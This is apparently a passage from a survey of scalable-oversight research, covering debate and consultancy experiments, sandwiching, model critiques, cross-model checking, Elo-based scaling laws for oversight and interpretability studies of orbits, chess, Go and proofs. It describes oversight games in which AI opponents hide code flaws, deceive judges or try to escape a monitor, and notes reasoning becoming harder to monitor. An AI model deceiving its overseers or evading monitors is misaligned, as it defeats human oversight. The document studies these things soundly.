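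They also doubt that debate can bring out everything a model knows. Some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and turning those into step-by-step arguments might take enormous trees of claims. Their preferred protocol, prover-estimator debate, would return no answer when small changes in the probabilities could change the conclusion. In an isolated data centre, that is safer than a false answer, because the developer can discard the work and start again. But a road agency deciding whether to keep a bridge open has to act even without an answer, and the bridge could collapse if it makes one mistake.

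## Experiments with weak judges and strong models, from 2021

A safety case that relies on debate needs evidence that judges reach correct verdicts with AI help. In 2018, Irving and colleagues could test this only with debates in which AIs revealed single pixels of an image, because language models could not yet argue in words. Researchers have since measured how often people and weak AI models reach the right answer with help from stronger models. These experiments require the researchers to know the right answer and keep it from the judge.

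### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who also co-wrote the ELK report, proposed a general design for such tests in 2021, called sandwiching. It uses a model that knows more about a task than one group of people and less than another. The non-experts train or question the model with whatever AI help the method being tested provides, and researchers score the result against the experts' answers. For instance, people who can't program could train a model to write code, and software engineers would then check whether it does as well as a model the engineers had trained.

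The experts cannot take any part in the training. If the method used their answers, a good result would be little evidence that it works on questions that have no experts.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) place Bowman and colleagues' 2022 question-answering experiments in the same line of work. Those experiments tested whether help from a model can bring non-experts closer to expert judgement.

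Sceptics pointed out that people already face this problem without AI. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but not how the law works, and their lawyer doesn't know the business. An owner who is also a lawyer would probably end up with a better contract. One early commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve sandwiching for tasks in general without a major conceptual advance. The reply was that a business owner can't study law for a year before signing each contract, whereas amplification might supply the equivalent of that extra thought.

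Sandwiching also suits some questions better than others. If experts and non-experts disagree about a moral question, neither group is necessarily mistaken, so the experts' answers are not an obvious standard. On questions of fact, it matters whether the non-experts haven't read a relevant text, can't do the reasoning, or don't know the field.

### A text the judge has not read

Many early debate experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could see a long passage and quote from it, but the judge saw only the question and the debate. The usual baseline was consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

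The first results came in two 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues, which reported that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. But Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that judges who could not see the passage did better with debate than with consultancy. When people acted as consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

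According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones, and found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks.

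How debate compares with consultancy also depends on whether researchers assign the consultant's answer or let the consultant choose it. Suppose a judge believes a consultant 80% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. If the researchers assign the wrong answer to half of the consultants, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the consultants choose their own answers and are right 90% of the time, the same judge will be right 74% of the time. A debate that brings judges to 70% accuracy would beat consultancy in the first case and lose to it in the second. In most of the early comparisons that favoured debate, researchers assigned the answers.

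### Critiques of summaries and code

A simpler form of help is a list of objections. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues found the same for code written by models. The critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist, so people who accepted every objection would have rejected some good work.

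Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Recursive reward modelling uses such critics to help people grade stronger and stronger systems, so it depends on critics improving faster than the work becomes harder to criticise. Otherwise, people will miss a growing share of the flaws, even though each new critic is better than the last.

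### Problems the judge can read but not reliably solve

In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues withheld only the correct answer from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, answered a question and argued for its answer. The same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer and didn't have to defend an assigned position. A weaker model then judged whether the proposer's answer was right. For the consultancy baseline, the researchers removed the critic.

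They used 976 programming contest problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out the rule behind some example grids and apply it to a new one. For both, the judge could read the whole problem and the proposed answer.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 rather than simple accuracy, because a judge can get high accuracy by approving everything. If 70 out of 100 answers are right, such a judge is 70% accurate but useless. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The score for wrong answers combines the share of the judge's rejections that were justified with the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. In this example, the judge who approves everything gets about 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the average is only 0.41.

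The table shows how much the critic added. A change of 0.01 in macro-F1 counts as one point.

| Task | Debater, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 61% | Claude Opus 4.5, 29% | 15.7 points |
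| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | 1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | −0.2 points |

Chance could easily account for the last two results, though gains of up to three to five points could have gone undetected. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, because its score without a critic was higher with those instructions.

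Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. They reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often judges checked. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge had worked through the problem for itself in at least 91% of full debates. In the other two, the rate fell once a critic was present, from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony.

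Five pairings are too few to establish this explanation. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge also stopped checking, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also can't separate the effect of either from that of general differences in ability between the models.

The benefit came mainly from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. This matters for training because a system rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. In the two Qwen pairings, hearing from two independent consultants instead of one made no detectable difference to the larger judge's score and lowered the smaller judge's by 5.6 points.

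### How much passed from the critic to the judge

To test what limited the judges, Elasky and colleagues gave the programming debates from the first pairing to a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter model that had taken part in them.

| Format | Score with the weaker judge | Score with the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
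| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Better judges scored much higher than weaker ones when they had no critic, but hardly any higher when they had one. In all three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic itself. So the critic's ability limited how well judges did, and the weaker judge came close to that limit. This is good evidence that a stronger model can convey what it can tell about an answer to a weaker judge.

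But the judge could check what the critic said. In programming, the critic could name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could trace how the program handles it. In a grid puzzle, the critic could show that the proposed rule gives the wrong result for one grid. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics might similarly expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but they have not tested this.

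A single critique also helped judges as much as a full debate. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rounds 94% to 99% of the time. In theory, debate relies mainly on the later rounds, which narrow a dispute about a huge argument to a single step. A contest program is short enough for one critique to identify the flaw directly, so these results do not test whether that narrowing works. The researchers also did not train the models on the judges' verdicts. Such training could make critics better at finding flaws, or debaters better at misleading the judge.

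### People, weaker AI judges and cooperation

Most recent experiments use AI models as judges because they are cheap and fast, although the purpose is usually to help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people and AI judges can respond differently to debate. It compares judges' accuracy before and after a debate, because a judge who is right 85% of the time afterwards may have been right just as often before.

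With GPT-5.2 as the judge, one version of the test raised accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two judges started out almost equally accurate, so initial accuracy alone does not predict which judges will benefit. Consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

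If arguments can confuse weak judges, it might be better for the strong models to settle their disagreements first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through a disagreement together, step by step, and then present the result. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find an agreed account easier to check, while stronger judges learn from the conflict.

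The results for judges of different strengths come from only one pair of consultants. Cooperation also removes the incentive that rival debaters have to expose each other's errors. Two engineers who share a mistaken belief about steel will agree without exposing it, and if both want to hide a fault, neither has a reason to mention it.

### Checking by a model of similar size

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tried an even simpler check that needs no argument. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the researchers measure how unlikely the second model finds each word or part of a word. For an answer with T such parts, the score is:

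surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that the second model assigns to part t of the answer. For a one-word answer, the score is 1/p, so an answer with a probability of 80% scores 1.25 and one with a probability of 2% scores 50. A high score suggests that the first model is wrong.

The researchers tested this by measuring how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the average over 15 pairs of models was 72.7%, compared with 59.5% for a method based on the first model's own uncertainty. A second model can detect errors that the first makes with complete confidence.

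The second model did not have to be larger. One of the best results on MMLU, 89.6%, came from two models with about seven billion weights each, though the checker alone got 72% of the questions right and the other model 56%. Across all the pairs, how well the method worked on MMLU was not clearly related to how much more accurate the checker was. Gorbett and Jana think that models from different developers make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

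This did not hold on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, where the method worked better when the checker was much more accurate than the model it checked. It averaged 78% when the gap in accuracy was large and 59% when it was small. With one pair of almost equally accurate models, it did worse than guessing. Two models that have never learned a fact may well rate the same wrong answer as plausible.

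When the researchers asked the second model directly whether an answer was correct, its replies on MMLU were barely better than chance, but the probability it assigned to the same answer helped to predict whether the answer was correct. So these models, too, contained information that was missing from their direct replies.

But the method would put a model at a disadvantage when it knows something nobody else does. If the bridge network correctly warns about a bridge that every other model considers safe, its warning will differ from what they predict and look like an error. Gorbett and Jana also never tested a checker that was less accurate than the model it checked, the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

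### How oversight fares as the gap grows

The overseer's disadvantage will grow if AI systems keep improving and people do not. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens then. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each player an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. The difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

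P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer) / 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a particular oversight game. To relate them to general ability, which they write as g, the researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In their model, a player needs some minimum ability g₁ to play at all. Between g₁ and an upper limit g₂, skill at the game rises in a straight line:

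E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Beyond g₂, more ability makes no difference, just as nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses. The slope α measures how much general ability helps in the game. If α is 0.5 for both sides and they are evenly matched when equally able, an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability is only 200 points ahead in the game, and the overseer wins 24% of the time.

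Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes from four games between language models. In the first, an AI system hid a flaw in a program and the overseer looked for it. In the second, five villagers tried to identify a secret killer among them. The third was a role-play in which a monitor tried to stop an AI system from escaping. The fourth was debate, with 20 questions from each of four datasets.

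The slopes for debate were the most encouraging. On three of the four datasets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at getting the wrong answer accepted. This makes sense because a stronger model argues better both for the wrong answer and against it. On the fourth dataset, neither the judges' ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

### A chain of overseers

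A large gap might be easier to cross in several steps. People could use a trusted system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that system to oversee the next. Recursive reward modelling depends on this kind of chain. Engels and colleagues worked out when it helps by multiplying the chances of success at each step, since every step has to succeed.

Suppose the final system has a lead of 500 points in general ability and 300 points in the game, and that each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. If the overseer faces the final system directly, the overseer wins 15% of the time. With an intermediate system halfway between them in general ability, the ratings look like this:

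| Contest | Overseer's rating | Opponent's rating | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First overseer and intermediate system | 0 | 50 | 43% |
| Intermediate system and final system | 250 | 300 | 43% |
| Both contests | | | 18% |

Two steps are better than one here, but four would lower the chance of success to about 14%, because each step becomes easier but there are more chances to fail. A chain helps only because this game favours the overseer, who would beat an equally able opponent more often than not. In games that favour the opponent, a single step appears to be best. Leike and colleagues left open in 2018 whether errors grow or shrink along such a chain. The partial answer here is that it depends on the game and the number of steps.

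For a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chances of success with the best number of steps were:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Secret killer | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the rest, but a judge choosing randomly between two answers would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate therefore mainly indicates that, with a gap this large, the judge has learned almost nothing from the debaters.

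These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The most capable model tested led the least capable by only 274 points, so a gap of 400 points lies outside the data. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue and that each step is independent of the others. The opponents had also been told to deceive but had not been trained to do so. Engels and colleagues say that more realistic games are the most important next step.

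### The answer key

In all the scored experiments, a person or a program could check the answer, however weak the judge was. Somebody had read the passage, written tests for the program or knew the correct grid. The experiments therefore leave out questions that no human can verify, which are the ones for which people would most need the methods. Even a perfect score would not show that the methods work on those questions, since a human simulator could achieve one too.

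The argument for sandwiching is that a method that works on tasks experts can check should also work on tasks they can't. Suppose a method lets beginners match trained engineers, lets engineers match leading specialists, and works in medicine and law as well. Nothing in the method depends on where human expertise ends, and Cotra saw no particular reason for it to stop working as soon as a model became slightly better than the best people. By this reasoning, researchers can do most of the work while experts can still check it.

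This is a reasonable bet for a model that is only a little ahead of the experts, but it becomes weaker as the model's knowledge becomes less like theirs. An expert's answer key contains only facts that people have discovered. Suppose a model uses 1,000 facts, people have discovered 600 of them, and assisted non-experts learn 570 of those 600. That 95% success rate would be impressive, but it would not be an estimate for the other 400. People may have missed those facts because they are hard to discover or explain, and the ELK counterexample relies on this possibility.

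Comparing assisted non-experts with assisted experts would not settle the question either. If both groups gave the same answers to questions with no answer key, that would suggest that the AI help had supplied most of the relevant knowledge. But both could have missed the same thing, as they would if nobody knew about the transistor effect in the SmartVault.

A better test would check answers against real events. The outcome of an election or a change in a share price can show whether a forecast was right even if nobody can explain it. Researchers could train one model on judgements that people make in advance with AI assistance, train another on what happened, and see how close the first comes to the second. This test could cover knowledge that no expert has, but it would need events that people can eventually observe and sensors that the AI system can't tamper with.

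Answer keys can also be wrong, and debate has exposed some of the mistakes. While running debates on another set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues noticed places where the official tests did not match the written instructions, and produced a corrected version. The people who wrote the key had missed these mismatches, but anyone could confirm them by reading the instructions, so this was knowledge that humans could verify but had not yet checked.

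### From the experiments to the bridge

The programming experiments most closely resemble the case of the arithmetic slip on page 400 of the bridge design. A critic better than the engineers at spotting errors could point to the line, and an engineer could redo the calculation. The results suggest that this would work as long as the engineer does redo it instead of just noting the critic's objection. The main uncertainty is whether it would work for a document as long as the design, which contains 18,000 calculations, with later figures depending on earlier ones, whereas a contest program is short enough for a judge to read in full.

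The agency can learn something about the brittle steel from the reading experiments, but only after a laboratory has tested the alloy. A debater could then quote the laboratory's report, much as debaters quoted a passage, but would have nothing decisive to quote before the test. Researchers could use sandwiching by choosing a kind of brittleness that metallurgists already understand and testing whether bridge engineers with AI help can identify it. If the engineers succeeded, it would show that AI systems can pass on specialist knowledge. But the systems would probably have learned it from the metallurgists' papers, so the test would not show that they could explain an effect nobody had described.

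A critic can do very little with a pattern that the network found across thousands of readings. A critic that shares the network's knowledge might agree with the warning, but it could not give the engineer something to check, such as a failing input. A second model without that knowledge would not have predicted the warning. The engineer can, however, check the record of 950 failures among 1,000 similar warnings. Since the agency eventually learns which bridges fell, it could measure whether assisted engineers use that record better than engineers working alone. This would show how well the engineers judge when to trust the network, even if none of them ever learned what pattern it had detected.

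## What people have learned from trained networks, from 2022

A road agency that trusts its network because of its record is using a pattern that nobody there understands. Researchers in physics, games and biology have tried to go further and work out what a network that predicts or plays well has learned. Their results bear on a premise of the 2021 ELK argument, that learning some facts by doing science may take far more computation than learning them by gradient descent. None of this work measured both amounts of computation for the same fact, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of what people managed to learn from trained networks, how much help they needed, and where they failed.

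### Newton's law from a trained network

Flint's imaginary society had a network that predicted the planets' movements, and it wanted to know the law behind them. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried something similar with real data. They took 33 years of positions and velocities, at half-hour intervals, for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). They trained a network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

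The network treats the solar system as a set of pairs, of which there are 31 × 30 / 2 = 465. For each pair, a small neural network takes in the distance and direction between the two bodies, along with one adjustable number for each body. Its output, F, has a size and a direction. The researchers fixed the rest of the design in advance. To get the acceleration a of body i, the model adds up the outputs for all the pairs that include it and divides by the body's own number, m:

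aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ, where Fᵢⱼ = −Fⱼᵢ

These are Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and his third, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Gradient descent adjusted the small network and the masses together until the predicted accelerations matched the observed ones. The resulting orbits stayed close to the real ones for several months before drifting away.

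The researchers then looked for a formula that would reproduce what the small network did. They used symbolic regression, a computer search through possible formulas, and gave it 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs. The search could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and it scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the best had the form of Newton's law of gravitation:

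F = G M₁M₂ / r²

M₁ and M₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant, which the search also estimated well. The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%. People can also apply the formula to a galaxy, while the network is accurate only on data similar to its training data.

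Lemos and colleagues trained a network first because searching for a formula in the raw data would have taken orders of magnitude longer. Gradient descent can follow a slope towards a better network, but a search over formulas has no slope to follow and has to try them one by one. Once the network was trained, finding the law took much less computation, as Christiano and colleagues had hoped it might if people could inspect a finished predictor. This counts against the premise about compute, at least for short laws.

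People supplied a good deal of the physics, however. Lemos and colleagues stress that the method needed Newton's second and third laws and an assumption of symmetry, and that their choice of coordinates made learning easier. Flint's society would not have had either law. The researchers also knew what the right answer looked like. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), an earlier version of the method did find a new formula when applied to a detailed simulation of dark matter. The formula predicts how concentrated the dark matter is from the mass of nearby cosmic structures.

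### Accurate orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, the general-purpose kind of network behind language models, with no physics built in. It had 109 million weights and was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval like a word, so that predicting a planet's next position resembled predicting the next word in a text. The network's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

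This network had no separate part for forces that the researchers could examine, so they tested it on a new task. Someone who understands gravity needs only a few examples to work out the force on a planet anywhere along its orbit. The researchers trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five samples. This produced a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not depend on distance.

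The test was fair, because symbolic regression recovered the correct law for all five samples when Vafa and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. They concluded that the transformer behaved as if it had different rules of thumb for different parts of the data instead of one law.

The two studies differ mainly in how much the network had to learn by gradient descent. Lemos and colleagues built a network with a component to represent the force and built in the rules for how forces move bodies, so training had to supply only one missing function. The transformer had to learn to predict positions without that structure, and many ways of predicting them don't use force.

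Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in Othello, a board game in which players place tiles and turn over their opponent's. Networks trained on game records learned to propose legal moves almost every time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to identify legal moves, which was all its training had rewarded.

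A network may predict well without having the knowledge people want from it. Christiano and colleagues listed seven signs that a network knows a fact, one of which is that the fact affects the training loss. If vibration readings alone predict bridge failures as well as anything else, a network trained to predict failures may never represent a corroded cable, and then even a perfectly honest reporter could not describe one. The cost premise does not apply to such a fact, because the network has not learned it.

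A language model that has read a physical law also may not use it. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text included plenty of physics.

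### Ellipses instead of forces

A network's failure at a new task does not reveal what it did learn. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of Vafa and colleagues' transformer. They found that it began training with no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, because it treated intervals like words. After training, the researchers could recover coordinates from its representation of the intervals with an R² of only about 0.86, which they argue is too rough for computing distances and therefore gravity.

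The researchers trained new transformers on simulated orbits, using ordinary coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use and measured how well probes could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) |
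|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for a method based on forces. If x is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then approximately:

x(next) = 2x(now) − x(before) + aΔt²

A planet that has moved from 0 to 1 along one coordinate would next reach 2 if no force acted on it, or 1.9 if the Sun's pull contributes −0.1. Given 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to the planet's path and extend it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

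The networks given more past positions also predicted better, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have chosen the network that represented forces less precisely. One of Flint's commenters had made a similar point, that a network can predict the planets' positions without using Newton's laws, and an honest account of this network's method would describe an ellipse.

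People can understand an ellipse, so the result is somewhat encouraging. But Liu and colleagues found it by testing for quantities they could already name, a limitation they acknowledge. A system that discovered laws by itself would need to search a network for simple relationships that nobody had thought of. For the unexplained pattern in the bridge data, nobody knows which quantity to test for, and finding it might take most of the effort. The orbit experiments skip that step, so they provide little evidence about the cost premise in the cases where it matters most.

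### Teaching grandmasters new chess ideas

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person, so it may use ideas that human players have never had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find some of these ideas and teach them to four top grandmasters.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, a list of numbers v. To find one, they compared positions from a line of play that AlphaZero favoured with positions from a line it rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity in a favoured and a rejected position, the direction has to satisfy this condition for each pair:

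v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The concept must be at least as strongly present in the favoured position as in the other. Unlike Liu and colleagues' probes, this method doesn't require anyone to name the concept first.

Many directions that meet the condition are useless, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether each concept could be taught to another network, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter removed the 27.1% of remaining concepts that human games already seemed to contain. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

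The grandmasters tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new set. They learned from examples of play, without an explanation in words.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people can learn something new from a network trained by gradient descent. But it comes from only four players, and some of their improvement may reflect practice with unusual positions. They may also have learned to choose AlphaZero's move more often without understanding why it is good.

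The 97.6% figure is hard to interpret because some of the rejected directions may have been noise, while others may have been real ideas that examples alone could not convey. Only the real ideas would support the cost premise. Because of the filtering, the grandmasters saw only ideas that had already proved teachable, so their success is weak evidence about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge.

*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects this work to ELK through an argument by Collin Burns, one of the researchers behind contrast-consistent search, that methods which find concepts without human labels should continue to work on systems more capable than people. Such methods would be an average-case approach to ELK, which aims to work on the networks that training usually produces. The chess results don't address the worst case, which was the ELK report's concern.

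### Go players after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They estimated the quality of each move using a program stronger than any human player, which simulated 58 billion continuations, or about 10,000 per move.

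Shin and colleagues found that Go players began to make significantly better decisions after programs such as AlphaGo overtook them. Moves nobody had played before also became more common and more closely associated with good decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Historical records can't rule out other causes. The standard used to score players also resembles the programs they learned from, so a player who memorised a program's usual openings would score well without understanding them. The professionals seem to have absorbed part of what the programs had learned, but the study doesn't measure how much they have yet to learn or what it would take to learn it. They still lose to the best programs, which could be because the programs use ideas that people find hard to learn, or only because the programs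 calculate faster.

### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

Christiano and colleagues used the example of AlphaFold to motivate the cost premise, and biologists understand parts of how the program works. It compares a protein's sequence of building blocks with related sequences from other species. Two positions that tend to change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein, a clue biologists were already using before AlphaFold. The program also gives a confidence score for each part of the shape it predicts, and a laboratory can check the prediction by measuring the protein's actual shape.

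Biologists can't state a rule that predicts a protein's shape from a new sequence as accurately as AlphaFold does. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but not the steps by which the protein folds. A researcher can therefore confirm that a prediction is right without knowing why the protein takes that shape.

This is consistent with the premise that a usable explanation would require enormous amounts of computation, but doesn't prove it. A better way of examining the network might put an explanation within reach. There may also be no equivalent of Newton's formula to find, if what AlphaFold has learned about natural proteins consists of many small regularities.

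### Proofs that a computer can check

The 2021 argument contrasts a network, whose knowledge is in its weights, with people who reason in steps they understand. The contrast is less sharp for recent language models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that finds a proof by trying ideas in words is doing something close to science in the ELK report's sense. If it has to put a discovery into words to make it, much of the translation is already done, and people mainly have to read and check the result.

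Mathematics offers the best examples. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. By August it could offer stronger evidence in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results that an internal version of its model Astra had produced on long-standing open problems. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean files contained no steps marked as unproved.

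As with any formal proof, mathematicians can verify these theorems without understanding why they are true. OpenAI also published a model's narration of its thinking for each solution. This may help readers, but Lean does not check whether it is accurate.

OpenAI also said in its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how often it had spent that much without finding a solution. The figure leaves out the cost of training the model and the time people need to understand the proofs. Researchers would have to compare those two amounts to test the cost premise.

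People's time may become the scarcer resource. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. An expert who needed a week to understand each manuscript would take almost 14 years to understand all of them.

Mathematicians do learn from such results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI says the disproof has already inspired further work. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a complete proof contains everything needed to establish its conclusion. A prediction about a bridge also depends on evidence about the world, and no proof checker can confirm that the evidence supports the prediction.

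### When the written reasoning is incomplete

Written reasoning makes it easier to learn from a model only if the model actually reasons in the text. A model may reach a conclusion inside the network and write a plausible account of it, or it may write in a way that people find hard to follow. Christiano had raised a similar worry about networks whose layers communicate in ordinary language.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This weakens the suggestion that language models have already done the work of translating their reasoning into human language. It does not show that recovering the missing information would take too much computation or human effort. To show that, someone would have to try to recover it and record how much of each they used.

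Even complete and accurate reasoning can leave out knowledge stored in a model's weights. A mathematician often tries one approach before another because it feels promising, and a model's choice of what to try next similarly depends on what it learned in training. This hardly matters for a proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how anyone found it. But suppose a language model trained on the records of a million bridges wrote that one bridge's readings looked like those of bridges that had failed. Even if this were an honest and complete report of its reasoning, the engineers still wouldn't know what the readings had in common.
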